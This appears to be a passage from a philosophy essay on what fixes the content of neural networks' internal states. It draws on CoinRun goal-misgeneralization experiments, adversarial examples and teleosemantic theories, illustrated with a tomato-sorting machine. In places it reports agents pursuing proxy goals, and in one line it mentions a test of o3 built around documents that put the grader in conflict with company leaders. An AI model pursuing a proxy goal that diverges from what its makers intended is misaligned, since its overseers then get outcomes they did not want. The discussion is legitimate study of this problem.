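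When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often at test, and more variety in training reduced the misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

A simplified calculation suggests why so few levels can matter. A classifier that detects the end of the level instead of the coin might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 in the 98 per cent of cases where the two coincide, for a loss of about 0.01. In the other 2 per cent, it might give the right answer a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6. The rare cases contribute 0.02 × 4.6, or 0.092, to the average loss, and the common ones less than 0.01. About nine-tenths of the loss comes from the few cases that tell the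 two properties apart, so further training can lower the loss most by correcting the classifier's answers in those cases.

A network can learn the wrong goal even when that goal and the intended one coincide only imperfectly in training. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the last chests, though it needed only half the keys.

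The same difficulty arises with larger models, so when Højmark and colleagues tested o3, they used invented documents that put the grader in conflict with the company's leaders.

### Does the test reveal the content?

Moving the coin shows which property the agent responds to, but responding to a property may not be the same as representing it. Dretske discussed a similar case in ocean bacteria. Some contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We can say the magnets misrepresented the way to oxygen-free sediment, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field and the bacteria were unlucky. The result of the experiment fits both descriptions.

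In CoinRun, the source of the reward supports the content *coin*, because the program gave points for touching coins and never for reaching the wall. But what the agent responds to supports *right-hand end*. Millikan and Neander have the same disagreement, except that here we can inspect the mechanism and run as many tests as we like.

Further tests by Langosco and colleagues showed that the agent's actor, which chooses its moves, had learned something different from its critic, which estimates future reward. Over 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been following the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall, where they were highest, but it went straight through all 114 times it got there.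 The actor had learned to go right and the critic to value being at the wall, although both had the same training history. It is therefore better to ask about the content of each vehicle than to ask what the network as a whole has learned.

### Regularities that nobody intended

The coin and the wall are both easy for people to see, but a network can also use regularities that people overlook. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For instance, a network might classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though it still looks like a dog to us. Such errors may come from regularities in photographs of cats that people overlook, rather than from flaws in the network that have nothing to do with cats.

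In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found evidence against this. They altered photographs so that a network would misclassify them, for example by labelling a dog as a cat, and then gave each photograph the network's wrong label. Almost all of these labels looked like mistakes to a person. But a new network trained only on these photographs did much better than chance on unaltered ones. The faint patterns added to the dog photographs must therefore also be correlated with cats in unaltered photographs.

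So a state in the first network could have helped it to recognise cats partly by responding to faint patterns that really are more common in pictures of cats. When the altered photograph of a dog activates this state, we can say either that the state misrepresents a dog as a cat or that it correctly detects the pattern, just as we can interpret the frog's response to the black pellet in two ways.

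Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, suggests that networks have stand-ins for concepts. A functional concept proxy is a part of a network that gives it abilities similar to, or even better than, those a concept gives a person, but that sometimes fails in ways that show it is only a proxy. Boge does not set a very high standard for real concepts. A parrot called Alex, for example, could say how two objects were alike or different, even if they were new to him. On this standard, a concept of a colour must belong to a small system of contrasting colours and shapes that the animal can combine in different ways.

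Some proxies fail as soon as the data change, as Clever Hans's did when his questioners did not know the answer. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network relies on features that still predict well in new data but that no human has a concept for. DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which predict the shapes of proteins, may be an example. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold2 was as accurate as experiments on two-thirds of the test proteins. Before then, a staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding project, had commented that AlphaFold's better predictions had not directly improved anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence determines its structure.

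Proxies of this sort make indeterminacy harder to detect. An experiment can separate *coin* from *right-hand end* because somebody thought of both. Langosco and colleagues recognised that other goals might fit their agent's behaviour, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, and used the permeable wall to test that one. But if another feature also coincided with the reward and we have no word for it, we will not know to test for it, so any list of contents that fit a model's history may leave out the right one.

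### Is it a mistake to want exact contents?

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond briefly to the whole problem, saying that worries about exact content are misguided in a scientific theory. *Deflationary Realism* (Coelho Mollo 2020) provides the background, arguing that cognitive scientists take a model of how people use public representations and extend it to the brain. Like other scientific models, this model is idealised and does not match reality everywhere. If so, we shouldn't expect it to give the exact content of a frog's signal, just as we don't expect a model that treats planets as points to give their shapes.

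This is a good reply when the remaining contents explain the same things. Biologists who attribute *fly* to the frog will explain its successes and failures in nearly the same way as those who attribute *flying, nutritious object*. It is not a good reply about CoinRun, because which runs count as failures depends on whether the content is *coin* or *right-hand end*. Someone who wants to improve the agent needs to know whether it has trouble recognising coins or is not looking for them. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves want a theory of content to account for error and predict the effects of interventions, so a scientific explanation needs content determinate enough to do both.

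"The Vector Grounding Problem" concludes that some of a tuned model's states are about the world and not just about text or opinion. This requires the content of those states to be at least partly determinate. But *the capital of Australia* and *what people call the capital of Australia* pick out the same city in almost every training example. Whether the vector grounding problem has a solution matters only if it matters which of these a state represents. To favour the first, the paper has to rely on the claim that judges rewarded answers for being true.

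Frances Egan takes the appeal to scientific practice further, arguing in a precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* that scientists always have pragmatic reasons for the contents they attribute. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, discusses one of Egan's examples, a neuroscientist who says that a neural state represents a face. The state correlates equally well with face-like shapes, or with two dots above a curved line, and Egan thinks *face* is just the description that best helps readers see why the research matters. Heemskerk replies that content has a real explanatory role in parts of neuroscience. Egan's account is plausible when the choice of content affects only the reader's convenience, but more depends on the choice in CoinRun, because the program awarded points for coins regardless of which description people found convenient.

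Claims about content can also become too easy to defend. Buckner points out that if an electron failed to attract a positive charge, physicists would doubt that electrons are negative, whereas if someone takes a wax apple for a real one, we conclude that they made a mistake, not that their concept means *apple or wax*. A theorist who insisted that the CoinRun agent's states mean *coin* could likewise call every missed coin a mistake. The attribution would then be compatible with anything the agent did, so it would need support from something other than the agent's behaviour, such as the source of the reward.

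### What bias and mechanism can settle

A network trained on ambiguous data still does something definite in new cases. Its inductive bias, which comes from the network's design, the training algorithm and the starting weights, inclines it to one solution over another. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that are simpler for them than the intended goal, or that turn up more often than the reward.

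In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. The reward doesn't explain this preference, because every rewarded object was both yellow and a diagonal line. A different network might have preferred shape given the same rewards.

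Inductive bias can therefore explain which property a network learns to respond to, and studying it may let us predict that property before training. But the bias does not provide a standard of correctness, since this agent would have learned to follow colour whether its designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things.

Looking inside the network can rule out some candidates. If no part of it carries information that separates gems from lines, Neander would say that none of its states can represent that difference. Shea rejects this restriction. A toad that moves to a place full of small black things that are not flies will do badly, and Shea thinks we can explain this only if its states were about flies, even though it could not tell flies from the other things. Facts about the mechanism therefore do more to determine content under Neander's theory than under Shea's, though Shea also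 needs them to find out which steps a network takes.

Dan Ryder gives mechanism a larger role, proposing that if a system has the function of finding statistical regularities, its states refer to whatever produces those regularities. This would suit networks that learn by prediction, since their states would refer to whatever best explains the patterns in their data. Shea objects with the example of a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look, smell and usual location of the plants, so the plants explain the regularities it detects. But its eggs would do just as well in a pool somewhere else, and we would not call spawning there a failure, so its states are about water. A network might similarly find the hidden cause of a pattern in its data even though its success depends on something else.

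Even the source of the reward does not settle whether the agent's internal state in the gem maze means "yellow" or "line". The program rewarded the agent for reaching an object that was both yellow and a diagonal line, and no training maze contained an object that was only one of these. Langosco and colleagues call choosing the yellow gem goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. A complete account of the agent's mechanism would show that it follows colour, but not whether following colour is a mistake.

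## How each view extends a concept to cases outside training

The yellow gem did not appear in the agent's training, and any model in wide use will encounter cases that were missing from its own. Asking whether training history settles how a model's concepts apply to such a case combines three questions: how the model will classify the case, what its internal state represents when it does so, and how its makers would want the case classified.

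Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that scores people who apply to a bank for a mortgage. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. It gives an applicant called Lucie a very low score, 550, and the bank rejects the application. Suppose that Lucie earns a living in a way that nobody in the old files did. Running SmartCredit tells us what score it gives, but not whether that score represents how likely Lucie is to repay or how an assessor would have scored the application, so it doesn't tell us whether 550 is correct. The bank may want something else, such as a person to review every unfamiliar kind of applicant.

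Once developers fix a model's weights, the weights and the input determine how it classifies a new case, or how probable each answer is. Training history affects this only through the weights it produced. On a historical theory, training history also affects what the model's states represent, so two tomato sorters with the same weights can represent different things if their training histories differ. The training data may express the makers' intentions badly, and those intentions may not cover the new case at all.

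### Normal conditions

A theory that ties content to past success has to explain what happens when circumstances change. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, approaches this by asking what it means for something to behave a certain way "under normal conditions". A mouse tends to get away from cats, but not when it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. We can't define normal conditions as those in which the mouse works properly, because we would then need to know what working properly is.

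Millikan argues that we have to define normal conditions by history. They are roughly the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them to survive, and she writes "Normal" with a capital letter to distinguish this from the statistical sense. Average conditions won't work, because if someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in a near vacuum, and Amos's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. The conditions in which a mouse would do best won't work either, since those include a world without cats.

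When Normal conditions no longer hold, a trait keeps its function but may fail to perform it, as a damaged heart does. Millikan gives the example of a toy train brake that Christopher Robin has made from string and calls a very good brake that hasn't worked yet. She points out that the joke is in "very good", since there is nothing absurd about calling it a brake.

On Millikan's definition, a thing can have a function because it is a copy of earlier things that performed it, or it can have a derived function, which comes from whatever produced it. If people set up a training procedure to produce networks that send ripe tomatoes to a shop, a network it produces can have that derived function even if it never learns to sort well.

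One Normal condition for the tomato sorter was that tomatoes turned red as they ripened, which was the only reason its camera helped. On a belt of tomatoes that stay green as they ripen, this condition fails, and we should expect the hidden unit to be wrong more often. But the unit's function is still to match ripeness, so we can still count a mismatch as an error.

A machine can also succeed without a correct representation. Suppose the unit comes on for an unripe tomato, but the packer drops it and boxes a ripe one instead. The shop gets what it wanted, but the unit was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Millikan ties content to what must be the case for a system to succeed in the Normal way, meaning the way that accounted for the successes that mattered in its history. On this view, the packer's lucky swap doesn't change what the unit represented.

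### How a function reaches a case that never arose

A training history contains a limited number of cases, but it can set a standard for others because what explains past success is usually a property or relation that new things can also have. The machine was rewarded, based on the taster's reports, for sending particular tomatoes because they were ripe, not because of their position on the belt. A tomato that nobody has grown yet can be ripe in the same sense.

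We can invent properties that match ordinary ones throughout the training history but diverge from them later. Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. We could likewise call a tomato "ripeish" if it is ripe and picked before 2030, or unripe and picked later. Every ripe tomato in the training set was also ripeish. But the tomatoes' taste depended on their ripeness, not on when they were picked, so training selected the unit for matching ripeness.

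Millikan describes the general pattern as a mapping rule between signals and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a beaver's splash, together with its time and place, is one signal, which represents danger at that time and place. The rule therefore covers a new splash even though no beaver has splashed at that time and place before. In honeybee dances, which carry more detail, the direction and length of one part correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, so a new combination of the two represents nectar in a place where no bee has found any.

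Some functions also adapt to circumstances. An octopus has mechanisms that evolved to camouflage it by producing patterns on its skin. When it settles on a seabed unlike any its ancestors knew, the resulting pattern has the function of hiding it there. Millikan uses this idea to explain how learning can give an animal states with new contents. If evolution favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, the state it produces after the animal meets a particular person can have the function of recognising that person, even though that person played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

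A network can acquire a rule in a similar way. In the tomato sorter, the rule is that the unit should be on if the item now on the belt is ripe and off otherwise. This rule covers items outside the training set without anyone having to list them. But it is only as definite as the explanation it comes from, and for some items that could end up on the belt, the sorter's history does not determine whether the unit should be on.

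### A green tomato and a red plum

Suppose the grower freezes the weights of the first sorter, the one whose trainer tasted the tomatoes, and plants a variety that stays green when it is ripe. Some soft red plums, which are ripe and safe to eat but aren't tomatoes, also get onto the belt by mistake.

In the earlier trial, the unit was on for 20 of the 100 tomatoes that were ripe but not red, and for 5 of the 400 that were neither. If it responds to the green variety at the same rates, the machine will send 20 ripe tomatoes and about one unripe one out of 100 of each. It will sort about 119 of the 200 correctly, compared with 100 for a machine that held everything back. A soft red plum will probably turn the unit on, because the camera and the pad can't distinguish it from a ripe red tomato.

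| | Ripe green tomato | Ripe red plum |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine does | Usually holds it back | Sends it |
| What the grower wants | Send it | Hold it back |
| Varitel semantics | Unit wrong when off | Unit probably right |
| Content about raters' beliefs | Unit wrong when off, if the taster would judge the tomato ripe | Unit probably right |
| Deployment functions | Unit wrong when off, if people use the machine for all ripe tomatoes | Unit right, but the machine fails |
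| Forward-looking content | No verdict | No verdict |

On Shea's theory, the sorter's task function is to send ripe tomatoes to the shop, and its training gives no reason to restrict this to varieties that turn red. If the unit stays off for a tomato that is ripe but still green, it misrepresents the tomato as unripe, and this misrepresentation explains why the tomato isn't sent. Shea's treatment of the toad that moves to a place full of small black things supports this verdict, because the toad's state also keeps its content in surroundings where the toad does badly.

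The plum is a harder case because everything on the belt during training was a tomato, so *ripe* and *ripe tomato* explain the machine's successes equally well. One way to choose between them is to include in a signal's content only the conditions that normally vary with it, the same rule that excludes gravity from the content of the frog's signal. During training, the item was a tomato whether the unit was on or off. By this standard, the unit means *ripe*, and its response to the plum is correct.

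The machine itself may still have failed, because design can also give it a task function, and the grower designed it to send tomatoes. But no part of the machine checks for tomatoes, so it can send a plum without misrepresenting anything.

On the view that training gives states content about raters' beliefs, the unit represents what the taster believes. The taster had no beliefs about the green variety during training, so if only actual past beliefs count, the theory doesn't determine what the unit represents in this case. If the content is what the taster *would* believe, we have to specify when, because the taster might think the green tomato is unripe at first sight but would change their mind after a bite. Since the taster's reports always came after a bite, the later belief is the better choice, and it gives the same result as Shea's theory.

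The plum case is no easier if we appeal to the taster's beliefs instead of the facts. The taster would believe that the plum is ripe and that it isn't a tomato, but the reports recorded only a judgement of ripeness. We still have to decide whether the unit's content includes the second belief.

On the account of deployment functions in Williams's *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, whether the unit misrepresents ripe green tomatoes depends on what people now use the machine for. If the grower uses it for all ripe tomatoes and only a few are green, the unit still helps mainly by carrying information about ripeness, so it misrepresents the green ones it misses. If the grower switches completely to the green variety, the unit helps very little, and it is less clear that tracking ripeness is its characteristic contribution, even though nearly every tomato it sends will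 be ripe.

In the plum case, the account can separate the component's success from the system's. The machine fails because the grower uses it to send tomatoes, but the unit correctly indicates that the plum is ripe. At a stall that sells any ripe fruit, the machine would succeed too. If nobody has considered whether plums are acceptable, there may be no intention that settles whether the machine succeeds.

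Buckner's theory does not settle what the unit represents for either fruit, because the machine's weights are fixed and it learned from an outside source that supplied the right answers. The theory would apply if the machine tried to predict the sugar in a drop of juice, measured it after each decision, and changed its weights when the prediction failed. Suppose this machine predicts little sugar in a ripe green tomato, but the reading is high. If errors like this would reliably make it depend more on softness, then its unit already represents ripeness, or perhaps sweetness, and was wrong about the green tomato.

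The machine predicts plenty of sugar in the plum and finds it, so the plum causes no such error. Without an error, the machine doesn't learn to treat plums and tomatoes differently, so the plum falls within the content. Buckner draws on William James, who thought that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, we would be unlikely to distinguish coldness from wetness. James also reported learning to tell claret from Burgundy by trying to predict their labels. The machine could learn to separate plums from tomatoes in the same way if they differed in something it had to predict, such as how they rolled off the belt.

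The three theories that give a verdict on the original machine agree about the green tomato. Their agreement depends on the taster finding out whether each tomato is really ripe, and on the grower wanting what the taster rewarded. Suppose raters had judged ripeness from photographs, and all believed that green tomatoes were unripe. For a ripe green tomato, staying off is correct if the unit's content is what the raters believed, but wrong if training reinforced the unit because most of the tomatoes they approved really were ripe. Similarly, if a grower uses the sorter trained with a colour chart to find ripe tomatoes, its unit should be on for a ripe green one according to its deployment function, but off according to its training.

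### When later training changes a function

Developers often train a model further to handle new cases, and users often find new uses for it. Either change could extend an old concept or replace it with a different one carried by the same internal state.

Many traits have changed function over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a penguin's flippers and an emu's small wings, which no longer have the function of flight, although their ancestors' forelimbs did. Godfrey-Smith accounts for such cases by tying functions to recent selection. Neander and Rosenberg (2012) instead suggest following a trait through its line of descent and dividing the line wherever selection for an effect starts or stops. On their view, the trait has a function only in the stretches where it was selected for the corresponding effect.

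A network's successive versions also form a line, and the same procedure gives clear answers for the sorter. Suppose the grower resumes training on the green variety with the same taster, and the machine comes to depend less on colour and more on softness. Selection for matching ripeness continues throughout, so the line has no dividing point. Ripe green tomatoes were always in the unit's extension, and training has only made the machine better at recognising them. If the grower resumes training with a colour chart instead, selection for matching redness replaces selection for matching ripeness, and the unit's content changes from ripeness to redness, even if the weights hardly change.

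Training on plums is closest to extending a concept. If the taster rewards the machine for sending ripe plums, this confirms the meaning *ripe* and rules out *ripe tomato*. If the taster penalizes it for sending them, later versions may come to mean *ripe tomato*. In both cases the earlier verdicts on tomatoes still stand, and the new training decides whether the concept covers plums, which earlier training had left open.

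We can't always tell from the new training alone whether a concept has changed. Suppose the bank retrains SmartCredit on records of who repaid their loans instead of the assessors' scores. If a score of 550 already represented the risk of not being repaid, the new training makes SmartCredit more accurate about that risk, but if it represented the assessors' opinion, the new training replaces its content. Someone who thinks preference tuning gives states content about raters' beliefs should therefore expect later training on checked facts to replace that content, while someone who thinks the states were always about the facts can treat the later training as a correction.

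Tying functions to recent selection also raises a difficulty for models whose weights no longer change. Selection on them ended with training, so they could lose their functions just by staying in use long enough. Biologists have a similar problem with traits that have stopped varying, since selection needs variation. In 1999 Schwartz proposed that such a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. A frozen sorter would then keep its function as long as it still finds ripe tomatoes. But the sorter is useful to the grower, whereas a trait is useful to the animal that has it. A historical theorist who accepts the proposal for networks lets present use help decide what a network's states mean, as Williams does.

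Cao describes a related proposal that ignores history and defines a trait's function as whatever the trait is now under selection pressure to do. The present environment determines that pressure. This suggests that the functions of a network in training change as soon as developers change the data or the reward, before any weights change. A frozen model would have no such functions unless we counted some other pressure, such as the chance that its owners will retrain or discard it.

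A new use can change a deployment function just as quickly. If a photographer borrows the sorter for an afternoon to pick out red tomatoes, the unit helps by matching redness, so on Williams's account it means *red* for that job and *ripe* again when the grower takes the machine back. Nothing in the machine has changed, so we would hardly say it had learned a concept and then forgotten it. The account therefore works well for deciding what counts as an error in the current job, but poorly for deciding what a model has learned.

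On Buckner's theory, a representation can improve a great deal and keep its content, as long as the learner's corrections lead it towards the same property. Its content can also be replaced, as when an unlikely series of revisions brings a child's representation of cats closer to tigers. If the representation lies midway between the two, it may be most likely to split into two representations. Buckner welcomes these possibilities as topics for further research and gives no general rule for deciding among them.

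### Contents that match no human concept

So far we have described the sorter's options with words such as "ripe", "red" and "tomato", but its history might instead pick out a property that no human concept matches. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather reports, crime statistics, social media posts and traffic data. It identifies a crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be an unknown disease, in which case we would only need to name it, but it could also fit our categories so poorly that we would struggle to say what sort of thing it was.

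Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of language models' internal states are partly or wholly alien to us, because the models' histories, the pressures on them and the conditions for their success are all unlike ours. This remains possible even though people wrote the training text.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes three things that "alien" could mean. A system might have predicates for properties that seem strange to us, as "grue" does. It might build its representations out of parts that are neither names nor predicates. Or it might have nothing like sentences with truth conditions, and instead express something like constraints on probabilities. Eklund reserves the word "alien" for differences of structure, which excludes strange predicates. But strange predicates are the most plausible of the three, and are enough to make a model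 classify a new case differently from its makers.

Suppose the grower, who now sells all kinds of fruit, trains the machine using sales records instead of the taster. The machine is rewarded for sending a piece of fruit if the buyer comes back within a week. The grower hopes this will teach it to pick ripe fruit, but it instead develops a state that tracks a certain balance of sugar, acid and smell, which we can call K. Most fruit with K is ripe, but some isn't, and some ripe fruit lacks K. There is no word for K, and a chemist's description of it might seem to us like an arbitrary list.

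On Shea's theory the state represents K, because its correlation with K explains why customers return. Saying that it represents *whatever brings customers back* would only restate the success we wanted to explain. If this is right, the state has a definite extension that includes fruit of kinds the machine has never handled. An unripe green plum with K is included, although the grower would want the machine to hold it back.

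Suppose that in a new batch of 100 pieces of fruit, 60 are ripe, 50 have K, and 40 are ripe and have K. The state is on for all 50 with K and, by mistake, for five ripe ones without it.

| | Right by K | Right by ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 95 | 75 |
| After correcting the state's five errors about K | 100 | 70 |

Correcting the state's errors would make the machine less useful to the grower. The state would be completely accurate about K, but the machine would send 10 unripe fruits and hold back 20 ripe ones. To get what the grower wants, a researcher would have to change what the state represents or how the rest of the machine uses it.

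The theories leave different amounts of room for such cases. If a state represents what raters believe, its content comes from human beliefs, so strange contents should be rare. If content comes from deployment functions, strange contents are possible, because a component can help people by doing something they couldn't have described, as the minerals in Roman concrete did. Buckner argues that learners that share an environment tend to develop more similar representations, because a learner with limited resources merges whatever makes no difference to its predictions. But people and language models only partly share an environment, since a language model in pre-training has to predict only text.

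Cappelen and Dever think that people could communicate with a system whose contents differ from theirs. In what they call bridging, people find a human concept that is close enough for the purpose, as "ripe" might be for K. In integration, they acquire the system's own concept. They could introduce a word such as "gloobish" and let the system's use determine what it applies to. If "gloobish" means "has whatever feature this machine picks out", it could apply to different fruit after retraining. But people could instead use the machine once to attach the word to K, and "gloobish" would then keep its meaning even if the machine changed. The grower could agree that the green plum is gloobish and still hold it back because it isn't ripe.
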